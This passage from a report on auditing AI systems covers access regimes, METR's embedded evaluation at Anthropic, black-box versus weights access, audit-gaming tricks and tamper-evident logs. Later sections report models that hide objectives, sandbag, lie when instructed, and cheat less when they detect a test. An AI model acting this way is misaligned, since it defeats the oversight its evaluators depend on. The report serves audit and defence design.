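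The European Commission's AI Office can go further with general-purpose models. Under Article 92 it can evaluate the model itself, appoint independent experts to help, and request access through an API or other technical means, including to source code. The Office must give a purpose, reasons and a deadline for its request. A developer who refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

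The main advantage of statutory access is that a provider can't choose a more lenient examiner, though it can contest a request in court. This will have little practical effect on credit scoring until December 2027.

### Vetted researchers under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act applies a similar idea to academics. Article 40 covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A researcher who wants non-public data applies to the Digital Services Coordinator, a national regulator. The researcher must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work, show they can keep the data secure, and promise to publish the results free of charge. The project must concern systemic risks in the EU or the measures platforms take against them.

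If the coordinator approves, it sends the platform a reasoned request. The platform then has 15 days to ask for a change, which it can do only on the ground that it doesn't have the data or that access would create significant vulnerabilities in its security or its confidential information. It must propose another way to meet the request, and the coordinator decides whether to accept it. A trade secret can therefore change the form of access, but the company that owns it doesn't make the final decision. The AI Act has no equivalent for academics who want to study a credit-scoring model.

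Researchers could not apply for non-public data until 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect, about twenty months after the Act applied in full. The first enforcement came under a separate part of Article 40, which gives researchers access to data that is already public. In October 2025 the Commission reached a preliminary view that Meta and TikTok had made researchers go through burdensome procedures. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for several breaches, including failing to give researchers access to public data. A platform can apparently obstruct a legal right of access for a long time with forms and unreliable tools, without refusing outright.

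### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator who works inside a company can see far more than one who sends in questions. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has company equipment and workspace. Anthropic's reason is that it wants to answer publicly for its decisions but can't publish everything relevant to them, because some of the information would help malicious actors or competitors.

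This builds on a pilot earlier in the year, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the pilot.

The Ukrainian article *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) quotes the terms of the new arrangement. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, privileged legal advice and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover.

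The terms for the first large report were looser. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, and the company could redact any non-public information. Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. METR was free to disclose that this evidence had been removed, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

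According to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Anthropic could have vetoed that earlier review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. However, the reviewers had seen only the company's own risk report. An evaluator with deeper access learns more that the company wants to keep confidential, so readers may get better-founded conclusions but see less of the evidence behind them.

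SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. SE Gyges argues that an accountant in that position would probably have to step aside, that METR has too few staff, and that its authority lasts only as long as Anthropic allows.

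The complaint about staff has some merit. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's effort at about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, with about fifteen staff interviews. METR looks better on money. It relies on donations and took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, though it accepted free tokens, the units developers use to measure model usage. In August, METR reported commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months.

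The hardest objection to answer is that Anthropic can revoke the access. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks, but a bank can't remove its examiners. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR could say so publicly, which would presumably cause the company some embarrassment, but no law would require Anthropic to let METR back in.

The proposed SAFE AI Act would be such a law in the United States. Its sponsors promise strong government oversight with due process, backed by civil penalties (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the discussion draft would place government evaluators inside frontier AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Two rival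 bills would rely on independent verification organisations instead. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, and the draft has one Republican backer. Like the state laws, it wouldn't cover the bank's vendor.

### Restricted release

A developer can also limit who may use a model. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the general public because of its hacking ability. It gave access to organisations it had chosen, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software, and offered them usage credits.

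Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* (2026) reports that people first dismissed such restrictions as marketing, but that incidents since then seem to support the companies. Epoch AI's review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found a real jump in Mythos' ability to exploit flaws, but found it unclear whether the model was better at finding them in practice.

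Restricted release protects the public from misuse but does little for accountability. Participants get query access to use the model, and they have no mandate to question how Anthropic built it. A software company left off the list has no independent body to appeal to, whereas an academic under Article 40 at least deals with a regulator.

| Arrangement | Who admits people | Who can refuse | Who pays |
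|---|---|---|---|
| Authorities under the EU AI Act | The authority | The provider, only by contesting the request in court | Taxpayers, sometimes the offender |
| Researchers under Article 40 | A national regulator | The regulator; the platform can only seek changes | The researchers' funders; the platform supplies the data |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic, by agreement with METR | Either side | METR's donors, with free tokens from Anthropic |
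| Government evaluators under the SAFE AI Act draft | The federal government | The company could not turn them away | Presumably taxpayers |
| Restricted release of Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic's credits, at least at first |

### Access as a security risk

Vendors rightly object that every new login, even one with modest access, gives attackers another way in. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that people can use an ordinary API to work out a model's characteristics, extract training data or train a cheaper imitation. The risk depends on what the login gives access to and how well its holder protects it, and METR's experience gives some evidence on both.

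METR's August account of two security incidents (2026) sorts company data into four categories. The first and least sensitive is published material. The second is unpublished results from public models and the keys to those models. The third is outputs from private models, reasoning that developers hide from ordinary users, and the keys to both. The fourth and most sensitive is business information such as model architectures, release dates and internal incidents. METR keeps the third and fourth categories behind information barriers. The confidentiality policy that METR (2026) described in February has six levels, and it covers conversations as well as computers so that fewer colleagues learn secrets they could leak.

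In March 2026 a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server behind a Google login, but a flaw in AI-written code on the server silently switched the login off. An attacker found the server, asked an agent for its access key, and used the key for three weeks to run public models. The stolen usage would have cost about $600,000 if the developer had not given METR the credits for free. METR was slow to notice because its evaluations often use huge volumes, its dashboard left out some of the blocked requests, and nobody had been able to set a spending limit on the key.

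In May, attackers who may have been looking for access to frontier models probed METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff into revealing their passwords. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database through its public transcript viewer. The database was meant to hold only data from the second category, but it also contained some private-model outputs. An independent researcher found the flaw, reported it and received a bounty. The attackers had touched the same entry point in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or read anything private.

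Role limits worked in March. The researcher had no access to the two sensitive categories, so a thief with full control of the server got nothing from them. But the key had no limits on where or how much it could be used, which would have stopped it from working on a personal server or running up such a large bill. In May the permissions were sensible, but they didn't protect the data because someone had put it in the wrong category.

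METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public services from its internal systems, expanded its logging, set up alerts for unusual use of keys, made credentials expire sooner and narrowed some permissions. Its security consultants checked its findings on the March theft and later tested its defences. Before publication, METR also showed the account to several AI companies it works with and made minor wording changes in response.

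Two near misses at one organisation can't establish how often auditors leak, but they do suggest that an auditor serving several developers is a more attractive target than one serving a single developer. That is a reason to keep the most sensitive items on the vendor's premises and to pay for the auditor's security, which a small nonprofit may not be able to afford. It doesn't justify refusing access altogether, because the hypothetical vendor already trusts nine of its own staff with the weights, and a supervised tenth person adds little to the danger.

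### How access arrangements decay

People's access tends to grow over time. Someone gives the bank's auditor access to the full logs to settle one question, and nobody takes it away. An employee moves from the loan desk to the risk department and keeps both sets of permissions. Each addition looks harmless, and people rarely complain about having access they no longer need. The bank should put an end date on every assignment and require a manager to renew it by name. People can also find new uses for data they already have permission to see. Jenkins and colleagues worry that others with access to surveillance data collected to protect users could use it for different purposes.

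The company under audit often picks the auditor. Anthropic's other embedded evaluator is the consulting firm Accenture, which is also a very large customer. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay for the work directly because pooled and government funding, which it says would be better, do not yet exist. Anthropic concedes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, so more such contracts are likely soon.

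Good evidence on this problem comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), an experiment by Duflo and colleagues with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. The plants normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants then polluted less. The experiment made these changes together, so it can't show how much was due to random assignment alone. Still, the bank's licence could include most of them at little cost. The regulator would choose the auditor from a short list of firms, and the bank and the vendor would split a fee fixed in advance.

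Emergency access is the easiest of these failures to overlook. Most systems let staff override the normal limits when waiting would do harm, on the understanding that someone will check afterwards. Røstad and Edsberg (2006) studied a month of access logs from hospitals in central Norway and found that staff had used the override on about half of the patients' records. This generated hundreds of thousands of log entries, too many for anyone to review. If the bank's risk officers can see a vendor's restricted files in an emergency, the permission should expire within hours, and its use should alert a named person outside their department. If they use it often, the bank has probably defined their ordinary role too narrowly and should widen it.

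## How much access an audit needs

It makes sense to decide which claim an audit will test before deciding how much access the auditor needs. The permission table lets the bank's external auditor inspect the weights under supervision, but the auditor may not need to. The auditor can check whether version 2 approves fewer people in group B from its decisions alone. Inspecting the weights would not show whether the vendor saw the wider gap before release, because that evidence is in the vendor's test results and its engineers' memories.

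| Claim about version 2 | Access that could test it |
|---|---|
| It approves group B less often than group A | Decisions, with each applicant's group |
| The gap grew because the model changed, not because the applicants did | Queries to both versions with the same applications |
| It has no hidden rule that a rare input sets off | Weights, code and training data, though even these may not be enough |
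| The vendor saw the wider gap before release | Internal test results and staff |
| The bank uses the same model that the auditor tested | Live decisions to compare with the answers the auditor got |

### The case for black-box access as the minimum

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) compares four things a provider could open to an auditor: the training data, the training procedure, the model's "skeleton" (its architecture without the weights) and the trained model itself. A single dataset, procedure or skeleton can produce many different models, some fairer or more accurate than others, so an auditor who sees only these first three can spot warning signs but can't determine how the finished model behaves. Around 2017, for example, Facebook's ranking system gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes, which unintentionally amplified emotional content.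 An auditor who read the training procedure might have questioned that choice years before a whistleblower made it public, but would still have needed the system's outputs to measure the effect.

Querying the trained model is the least intrusive way to see what it does. The auditor can invent applicants to a bank and test the model on them before release. The same test works after the vendor changes the architecture, so a regulator could use one procedure for many models. Cen and Alur overstate a further advantage when they say that a model's answers to an auditor are guaranteed to match its behaviour in practice, whereas a human hiring panel can behave well while someone is watching. A provider can change the model's answers before the auditor sees them. Cen and Alur later mention manipulation as a concern for future work.

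Cen and Alur don't claim that queries are always enough. Queries can't reveal whether the developers followed good practice or what they intended, and US courts often care about intent. To work out what else an auditor needs, Cen and Alur treat the audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts by presuming, for example, that the model complies with the law, and abandons that presumption only if the evidence is strong enough.

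New York City's Local Law 144 calls for "statistically significant" bias audits without saying whether the auditor should presume compliance or non-compliance. If the auditor presumes compliance, an employer gains by handing over as little data as possible, because a small sample rarely proves a violation. Presuming non-compliance instead gives the employer a reason to share more. The bank could write a presumption of non-compliance into its licence and require the vendor to show that the gap is below an agreed size.

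### The case that black-box access is insufficient

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors who can only query a system cannot try every possible input. These auditors have to guess which inputs matter, and they can easily miss a backdoor, meaning behaviour that only a particular rare input triggers. They also cannot distinguish a model's behaviour from the effects of the filters around it. When they find a fault, they learn little about its cause, so the developer may simply train the model on the failed examples without fixing the underlying problem. Explanations based only on queries often fail to identify which inputs caused a decision. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct only those answers.

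An auditor who has a model's weights can calculate which small change to an input would change the output most, instead of searching by trial and error. Casper and colleagues note that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on closed language models using full access to open models, then tried them on the closed ones. Auditors who can train a model further can also check whether it still has an ability that its developer tried to remove.

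Their best example concerns sycophancy, a language model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose an auditor suspects that a model adjusts its answers to the user's politics. An auditor who can only query the model has to look for a pattern in its answers, but one who can also read its internal activations can train a classifier to guess the user's politics from them. If no classifier can, the model is probably not using that information. The bank's auditor could run the same check for group membership. A classifier that succeeded would prove less, since a model can encode a fact without acting on it.

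Outside-the-box access helps auditors decide what to test. If an auditor learns that the training labels came from an unrepresentative group of people, the auditor can test for biases that group may have introduced. The developer's own results save the auditor from repeating work, and the developer's records show how it responded to those results.

Casper and colleagues suggest several ways to prevent the leaks that providers fear. The auditor can run tests on the provider's servers through an interface that never releases the weights, or develop tests on a mock model and have them run on the real one. The auditor can also work on site, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors do at nuclear facilities.

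The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because a minimum level of access can still be insufficient. But much of Casper and colleagues' evidence on attacks comes from image and language models, which accept a huge variety of inputs. A credit-scoring model may have only a few dozen inputs, most of them numbers or yes-or-no answers, so an auditor can explore them much more thoroughly.

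The closest test of such a model comes from medicine. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models on stroke patients' records, with 25 inputs each, and made 24 copies, each with one planted flaw. Some copies underestimated the risk for a subgroup of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and the rest had predictions that jumped at an implausible point. The language model GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times, using only a tool that returned predictions. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits, and a typical audit took 16 minutes. For two unflawed neural networks, access to the weights barely improved GPT-6 Astra's written description, which reproduced 94.7% of the variation in the predictions without the weights and 95.1% with them.

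This is encouraging for the bank, but GPT-6 Astra also raised many false or trivial alarms. Of its 1,089 checkable reports, 60% failed the check that Liu and Yang set in advance. Most of the failures described real but small effects, while 15% of all checkable reports had no basis in the model. A simple script found all 24 flaws, though its authors knew what kinds to look for. The tool also returned log-odds, which are probabilities on another scale, so the vendor would have to grant grey-box access to provide the same output. The underestimated subgroups each covered at least 6% of patients, so the result doesn't address the worry about rare triggers.

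### Trading access for queries and computing power

Goyal and colleagues, who include Cen, tried to measure how much extra access is worth. They replaced the human auditor with a "probe", a small neural network that they trained to carry out the audit. They then varied three resources together:

- access, starting with the model's output and adding its hidden layers (the stages of calculation between input and output) one at a time
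- data, measured by the number of queries
- compute, measured by the number of parameters in the probe

Researchers trained probes for each combination of query count and access level, tested them on cases not used in training, and drew contour lines through the combinations that scored equally well. If one line passes through both "many queries, little access" and "few queries, much access", an auditor can trade one for the other.

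The first task was to estimate the gap between a model's approval rates for two groups. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes and let the probe query each one between four and 100 times. Except with the smallest probes, more queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. Larger probes reduced it by 2 to 10 points, and more access by only 1 to 3 points, which makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the outputs. A larger probe matters less to a human auditor, who can subtract one approval rate from the other without training a network.

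The second task was to catch a developer who receives one query but reports the model's answer to a different one. Goyal and colleagues chose the substitute query so that the decision flipped while the model's apparent confidence stayed about the same. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a random falsified answer a higher suspicion score than a random honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

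With output labels alone, the probe scored about 0.50 regardless of its size or number of queries. The raw score behind each label added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. With all of this access, the average was still only about 0.7, although that average includes probes with very few queries. This task required access to more than the labels, but that access didn't make detection reliable.

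In the third task, the probe had to recognise lies by four open language models that had been told to deceive. The hidden layer nearest the output added 0.13 to the average score, and layers further from the output added at most 0.01 each.

| What the probe had | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | 0.90 |
| 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.98 |
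| 3,000 transcripts, full access, same kind of lie | 0.99 |
| 3,000 transcripts, full access, new kinds of lies | 0.67 |

One hidden layer therefore helped the probe more than 2,900 extra transcripts did, though for Mistral, one of the four models, more data could make up for the missing layers. The fall to 0.67 is more worrying. The new lies included cases where a model denied knowing something because the user had stated a harmful purpose. More transcripts often made the probe slightly worse at these, probably because it had learned quirks of the lies in its training data. An auditor who buys a lie detector should ask which lies it was trained on.

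The classifiers in the first two tasks were tiny, with five inputs and 56 hidden units, and were trained on randomly generated data rather than credit files. Goyal and colleagues needed over a thousand models with known answers to train each of those probes, whereas the bank's auditor has one or two models and no known answers. Their contour charts show the best of 64 runs, so an auditor with one attempt should expect to do worse. A better method might get more out of the same resources, though. The broad pattern is more likely to hold for the bank than the exact figures: a vendor that won't show its weights can reasonably offer more queries instead when the audit is about approval gaps, but not when it is about whether the vendor's answers are genuine.

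### How many applicants the bank's auditor needs

An auditor who tests too few applicants can easily miss a real gap. Suppose the auditor wants 95% confidence and 80% power. At 95% confidence, an auditor comparing two groups with equal approval rates would wrongly report a gap one time in 20. At 80% power, the auditor would miss a real gap of the stated size one time in five. The number of applicants needed from each group is approximately

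n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values that correspond to 95% confidence and 80% power. For version 2, with rates of 62% and 56%, n is about 1,050. For version 1, with rates of 62% and 59%, it is about 4,160. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the sample. An auditor whose contract allowed only 200 applicants from each group would detect the six-point gap less than a quarter of the time, and it would be a mistake to treat the resulting "no significant difference" as a clean bill of health.

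The bank decides 40,000 applications a year, so its records probably contain enough cases unless group B is small. Even with unlimited data on group A, the auditor would need about 2,100 people from group B to detect the three-point gap. The auditor must also know which group each person belongs to. Cen and Alur point out that Local Law 144's rules forbid auditors from inferring a missing race or sex, so a large dataset can still contain too few usable records.

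But people mainly want to know whether the gap grew. If the auditor compares last year's applicants under version 1 with this year's under version 2, all four approval rates are uncertain, and by the same method the auditor needs about 8,360 applicants per group for each version. The auditor also can't rule out that the applicants changed between the two years.

Running the same applications through both versions removes that second problem and greatly reduces the first, because the uncertainty comes only from applicants whose results differ between versions. Suppose version 2 reverses the decision for 5% of group A, half losing approval and half gaining it, and for 7% of group B, with 5% of the group losing approval and 2% gaining it. About 1,040 applicants per group would then be enough. The bank should therefore insist that the vendor keep version 1 available for queries after replacing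 it. That access may be more useful to the auditor than the weights of version 2.

### Passing an audit with a different model

All these calculations assume that the auditor gets honest answers. Vadlamani and colleagues cite the Volkswagen scandal, in which software detected emissions tests and made diesel cars run more cleanly during them. Researchers use the term "fairwashing" for manipulation that makes an unfair model look fair.

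*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent example involving Meta, taken from a 2025 Reuters investigation. Japanese regulators were looking for scam advertisements in Meta's public Ad Library. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names they searched for, repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the scams it found. The regulators saw fewer scams in the library, and Meta avoided the cost of checking its advertisers systematically.

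A provider may need to change very few answers to hide a gap in approval rates between two groups. Changing one decision moves a group's approval rate by one divided by the number of people from that group in the audit. To hide the part of a gap that exceeds the permitted limit, the provider must change at least as many answers as that excess multiplied by the size of the smaller group. In an audit of 400 people split equally, changing two answers hides one percentage point. If the bank's regulator tolerated a three-point gap, the vendor could pass an audit of 2,100 applicants by changing 32 answers.

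Godinot and colleagues describe a defence using "canaries", queries whose true answers the auditor already knows. If a provider changes m of n answers and the auditor has included k canaries that look like ordinary queries, the chance of catching at least one change is 1 − (1 − m/n)ᵏ. With 32 changes among 2,100 answers, 100 canaries would catch the vendor about 78% of the time. The bank can easily supply canaries from applications that version 2 scored before anyone announced an audit.

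They also propose hiding the real audit queries in a longer list. The provider must answer every query and commit to the answers. The auditor then retrieves some of the answers with a cryptographic method that hides from the provider which ones were chosen. Since the provider doesn't know which answers the auditor will see, it has to falsify many more to be confident of passing, and each extra false answer raises the chance that a canary will expose the provider.

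A provider can also answer the audit honestly and switch models afterwards. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much harm this could do in the worst case, where the new model gives the same answers as the old one for everyone in the audit and any answer for everyone else. Suppose the bank's 40,000 applicants are split equally between the groups and the auditor checks 8,320 of them, enough to detect version 1's three-point gap. By their formula, the vendor could widen the gap by about 55 points without contradicting any audited answer. In practice, the bank would notice because its approvals would collapse. In experiments with ordinary models, the possible increase was smaller than the theory allows, and larger audits reduced it further without eliminating it.

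The access an auditor needs to expose these tricks depends on which one the vendor uses. Access to hidden layers helped Goyal and colleagues' probe because, when a vendor returns another applicant's answer, the activations don't match the submitted application. That access would not help if the vendor ran a separate, fairer model for the auditor, since everything inside that model would be consistent. Access to the weights has the same limitation because the vendor could hand over the wrong ones, so the auditor would need a cryptographic check that they belong to the model in use.

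Live decisions are better evidence of whether the vendor has switched models. The auditor can resubmit applications that the bank has already scored and look for differences, or send unannounced queries through an ordinary customer account. A mismatch may have an innocent cause, such as an update in between, but the vendor would have to explain it. The auditor can also use data it already holds. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) combines queries with the auditor's labelled dataset to detect when a provider's answers stray too far from the truth. This works only if the provider doesn't know exactly what the auditor knows.

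Vadlamani and colleagues recommend that auditors keep monitoring a system after release, even if its provider is honest, because its users and the ways they use it change. For the bank, that could mean recalculating the approval gap from live decisions every quarter.

### Searching for a hidden objective

Deeper access ought to help most when behaviour is rare or concealed. In 2025 Marks and colleagues, including researchers at Anthropic, tested this with an auditing game. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. According to Goyal and colleagues, access to the weights and training data led to success, while the team limited to an API failed.

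The game is good evidence that more access can help, but only one team lacked it. The other teams received both the weights and the data, so it is hard to know which made the difference.

Sheshadri and colleagues' own experiment suggests that the weights may not have been the main reason. They trained 56 language models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russian interests, and to deny it when asked. An AI investigator then questioned each model with different sets of tools. With ordinary conversation alone, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, a black-box one in which another AI model wrote varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or altered the model's activations did worse than the best black-box tools, and one reduced the success rate to 22.3%.

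The investigator never saw the training data, so the two results are compatible if the result of the earlier game depended mostly on access to such data. The best tool also required the model to continue raw text outside the usual chat format. A provider's standard interface may not permit this, so even a black-box auditor may need to negotiate for special access. No tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points on models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations and then received the more thorough of two kinds of training to conceal it.

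### Models that recognise tests

Some language models can detect from context that they are being tested and may then behave differently, whereas a credit-scoring model computes the same score whoever submits the application, unless someone has programmed it to do otherwise. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) argues that full access to the weights and training logs does not resolve the problem for models that adjust their behaviour when they detect an evaluation. Rost contrasts them with COMPAS, the sentencing tool in the Loomis case, whose opacity a court could have removed by ordering disclosure. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found that auditors who could read activations correctly judged whether a model was deliberately underperforming for only one of five models, and for only two of five when they could also train the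 models.

Recognising a test can change a model's behaviour considerably. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced the previous version's cheating only from 57% to 53%. The experiment was quick and used a single task, and peralice describes the findings as very tentative.

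Internal access can reveal that a model has recognised a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for signs of this recognition in models' activations and found that what models represent internally can differ from what they say, so an auditor who reads only the transcripts may miss it. But an auditor who knows that a model recognised a test may still not know what it would have done otherwise. Anthropic has complete access to its model Claude Mythos 5.2, and its investigators linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that Anthropic published little or nothing on how far that awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

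It is not obvious whether models behave better or worse in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how OpenAI's agents handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, with the correct purpose and an incorrect one shifting the results substantially in opposite directions. This may explain peralice's result, since the added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

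OpenAI has begun to track directly how its models' behaviour differs between tests and real use. To do the same, an outside auditor would need records of how the model behaves in real use, and a provider may be more reluctant to share those than a test account.

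## Building an audit log whose alteration can be detected

An audit log is a time-ordered record of events and decisions, kept so that others can reconstruct what happened and who authorised it. Records of live decisions help an auditor only if nobody has edited them since. Most banks already keep logs, but the people who run a log can usually change it, and they may also be the people under investigation. Software companies often call audit logs "immutable". In practice, this means tamper-evident, meaning that someone can still alter the file but an outsider who checks it can detect the change.

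### What to record

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose chatbot recommends a mortgage that the bank's underwriters later judge unsuitable. To investigate, the bank must find out which version of the chatbot was running that day, how staff had configured it and who had approved it. In many organisations, those facts are scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads.

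The proposed remedy is a single log for technical events and human decisions. Software automatically records technical events, such as a finished training run, a deployment or a changed setting. People record approvals, waivers and attestations. An approval authorises something, such as a dataset or a release. A waiver allows a departure from the normal controls for a limited time or purpose. In an attestation, somebody vouches for a statement, such as that an evaluation is complete. Each of these entries identifies the person responsible and gives the reason, scope, any conditions and supporting documents.

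The design has three layers:

- **Capture:** small programs attached to existing software send an event to the log whenever something happens, and staff enter their decisions through a form.
- **Store:** the system adds each event to the end of the log and links it to the one before.
- **Use:** reviewers check that the log is intact, search it, compare versions of a model and export evidence.

Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source version for language models. It shows that the design is feasible, but they leave it to future research to find out how auditors would use such a log. Every event has the same core fields, so the bank needs only a new event type to record loan decisions. A complete entry for one refusal might look like this, with shortened hashes:

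| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| event_id | 11207 |
| timestamp | 2026-04-14T10:42:07Z |
| system | Retail loan platform |
| actor | Loan officer, staff number 2281 |
| event_type | DecisionMade |
| model_id | Vendor's credit score, version 2 |
| dataset_id | Vendor's reference number for the training data |
| deployment_id | Retail loans, live since 5 January 2026 |
| details | Application 7Q4M; fingerprint of the application file; score 612; cut-off 620; refused; officer opened the file and did not override the score; link to the reasons sent |
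| prev_hash | 7be2…40c1 |
| curr_hash | c91d…a83e |
| sig | Bank's digital signature |

Recording what people did matters because logs often omit it. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that records of inputs, outputs and errors miss many serious failures, which arise when people and AI systems hand work to each other or when nobody exercises oversight. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies tend to offer an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. It would rather they name the reviewer and state what that person has authority to decide, what should trigger an intervention and how to escalate a problem.

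A regulator or industry body can add rules to the core fields. For high-risk systems, Ojewale and colleagues suggest requiring an approval in the log before any deployment. A deployment with no logged approval would then be easy to find.

### How a hash chain exposes a change

A hash is a short fingerprint of data that changes if the data change at all. SHA-256, the function most of these systems use, turns a file of any length into a 32-byte fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files that share one. In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint also depends on the fingerprint before it. *AuditableLLM* (2025), a logging system for changes to language models, uses a formula that amounts to

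hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁ ‖ H(entryₜ))

where H is the hash function, hₜ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint and ‖ means "joined to".

A toy version computes each fingerprint by multiplying the previous one by 31, adding the applicant's credit score and keeping the last three digits. If the chain starts from 1 and the first applicant scored 612, the first fingerprint is 31 × 1 + 612 = 643. The second applicant scored 637, so the next is 31 × 643 + 637 = 20,570, which becomes 570.

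Suppose a loan officer refuses this second applicant, whose score is above the cut-off of 620. After a complaint, the officer changes the recorded score to 587 to make the refusal look correct.

| Entry | Original score | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint recalculated after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 612 | 643 | 643 |
| 2 | 637, later changed to 587 | 570 | 520 |
| 3 | 701 | 371 | 821 |

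Anyone who recalculates entry 2 now gets 520, but the log still contains 570. If the officer replaces 570 with 520, entry 3 no longer matches, because 371 was calculated from 570. The officer would have to rewrite every later entry as well. The toy function has only a thousand possible fingerprints, so a forger could find a matching false entry by trial and error, but SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶, which makes that search impractical.

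### Copies that the bank does not control

A loan officer probably can't rewrite every later entry, but the bank's database administrator can. The rewritten log, with fingerprints 643, 520 and 821, passes every internal check. Nakrani (2026) acknowledges this weakness in *AuditWeave*, a logging library for AI-assisted work. Deleting the latest entries is even easier, because entries 1 and 2 form a valid chain without entry 3. Ojewale and colleagues say that recalculating the chain also reveals whether anyone has cut it short, but this works only if the reviewer knows how long the chain should be or how it should end.

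The bank can solve both problems by regularly sending the latest fingerprint and the number of entries to someone it doesn't control. If the regulator received "three entries, 371" on the day, a chain ending in 821 is clearly a later version. The regulator can't learn anything about the applicants from the fingerprint, so even a secretive vendor could do the same with its own log. In 1995 the company Surety began publishing fingerprints of its customers' documents in the classified advertisements of the *New York Times*, since nobody could recall every copy of the newspaper.

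Digital signatures show who wrote an entry, but they don't stop the bank from rewriting its log and signing it again. They help more when different people hold the keys. For example, loan officers could sign their own entries, and the regulator could countersign the latest fingerprint. An independent time-stamping service can also sign the fingerprint with the date, so the bank can't write a new history later and backdate it.

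The administrator can still rewrite anything added since the bank last sent a fingerprint. With 40,000 decisions over about 250 working days, sending a fingerprint daily leaves up to about 160 decisions open to alteration. Sending one hourly would take almost no extra resources.

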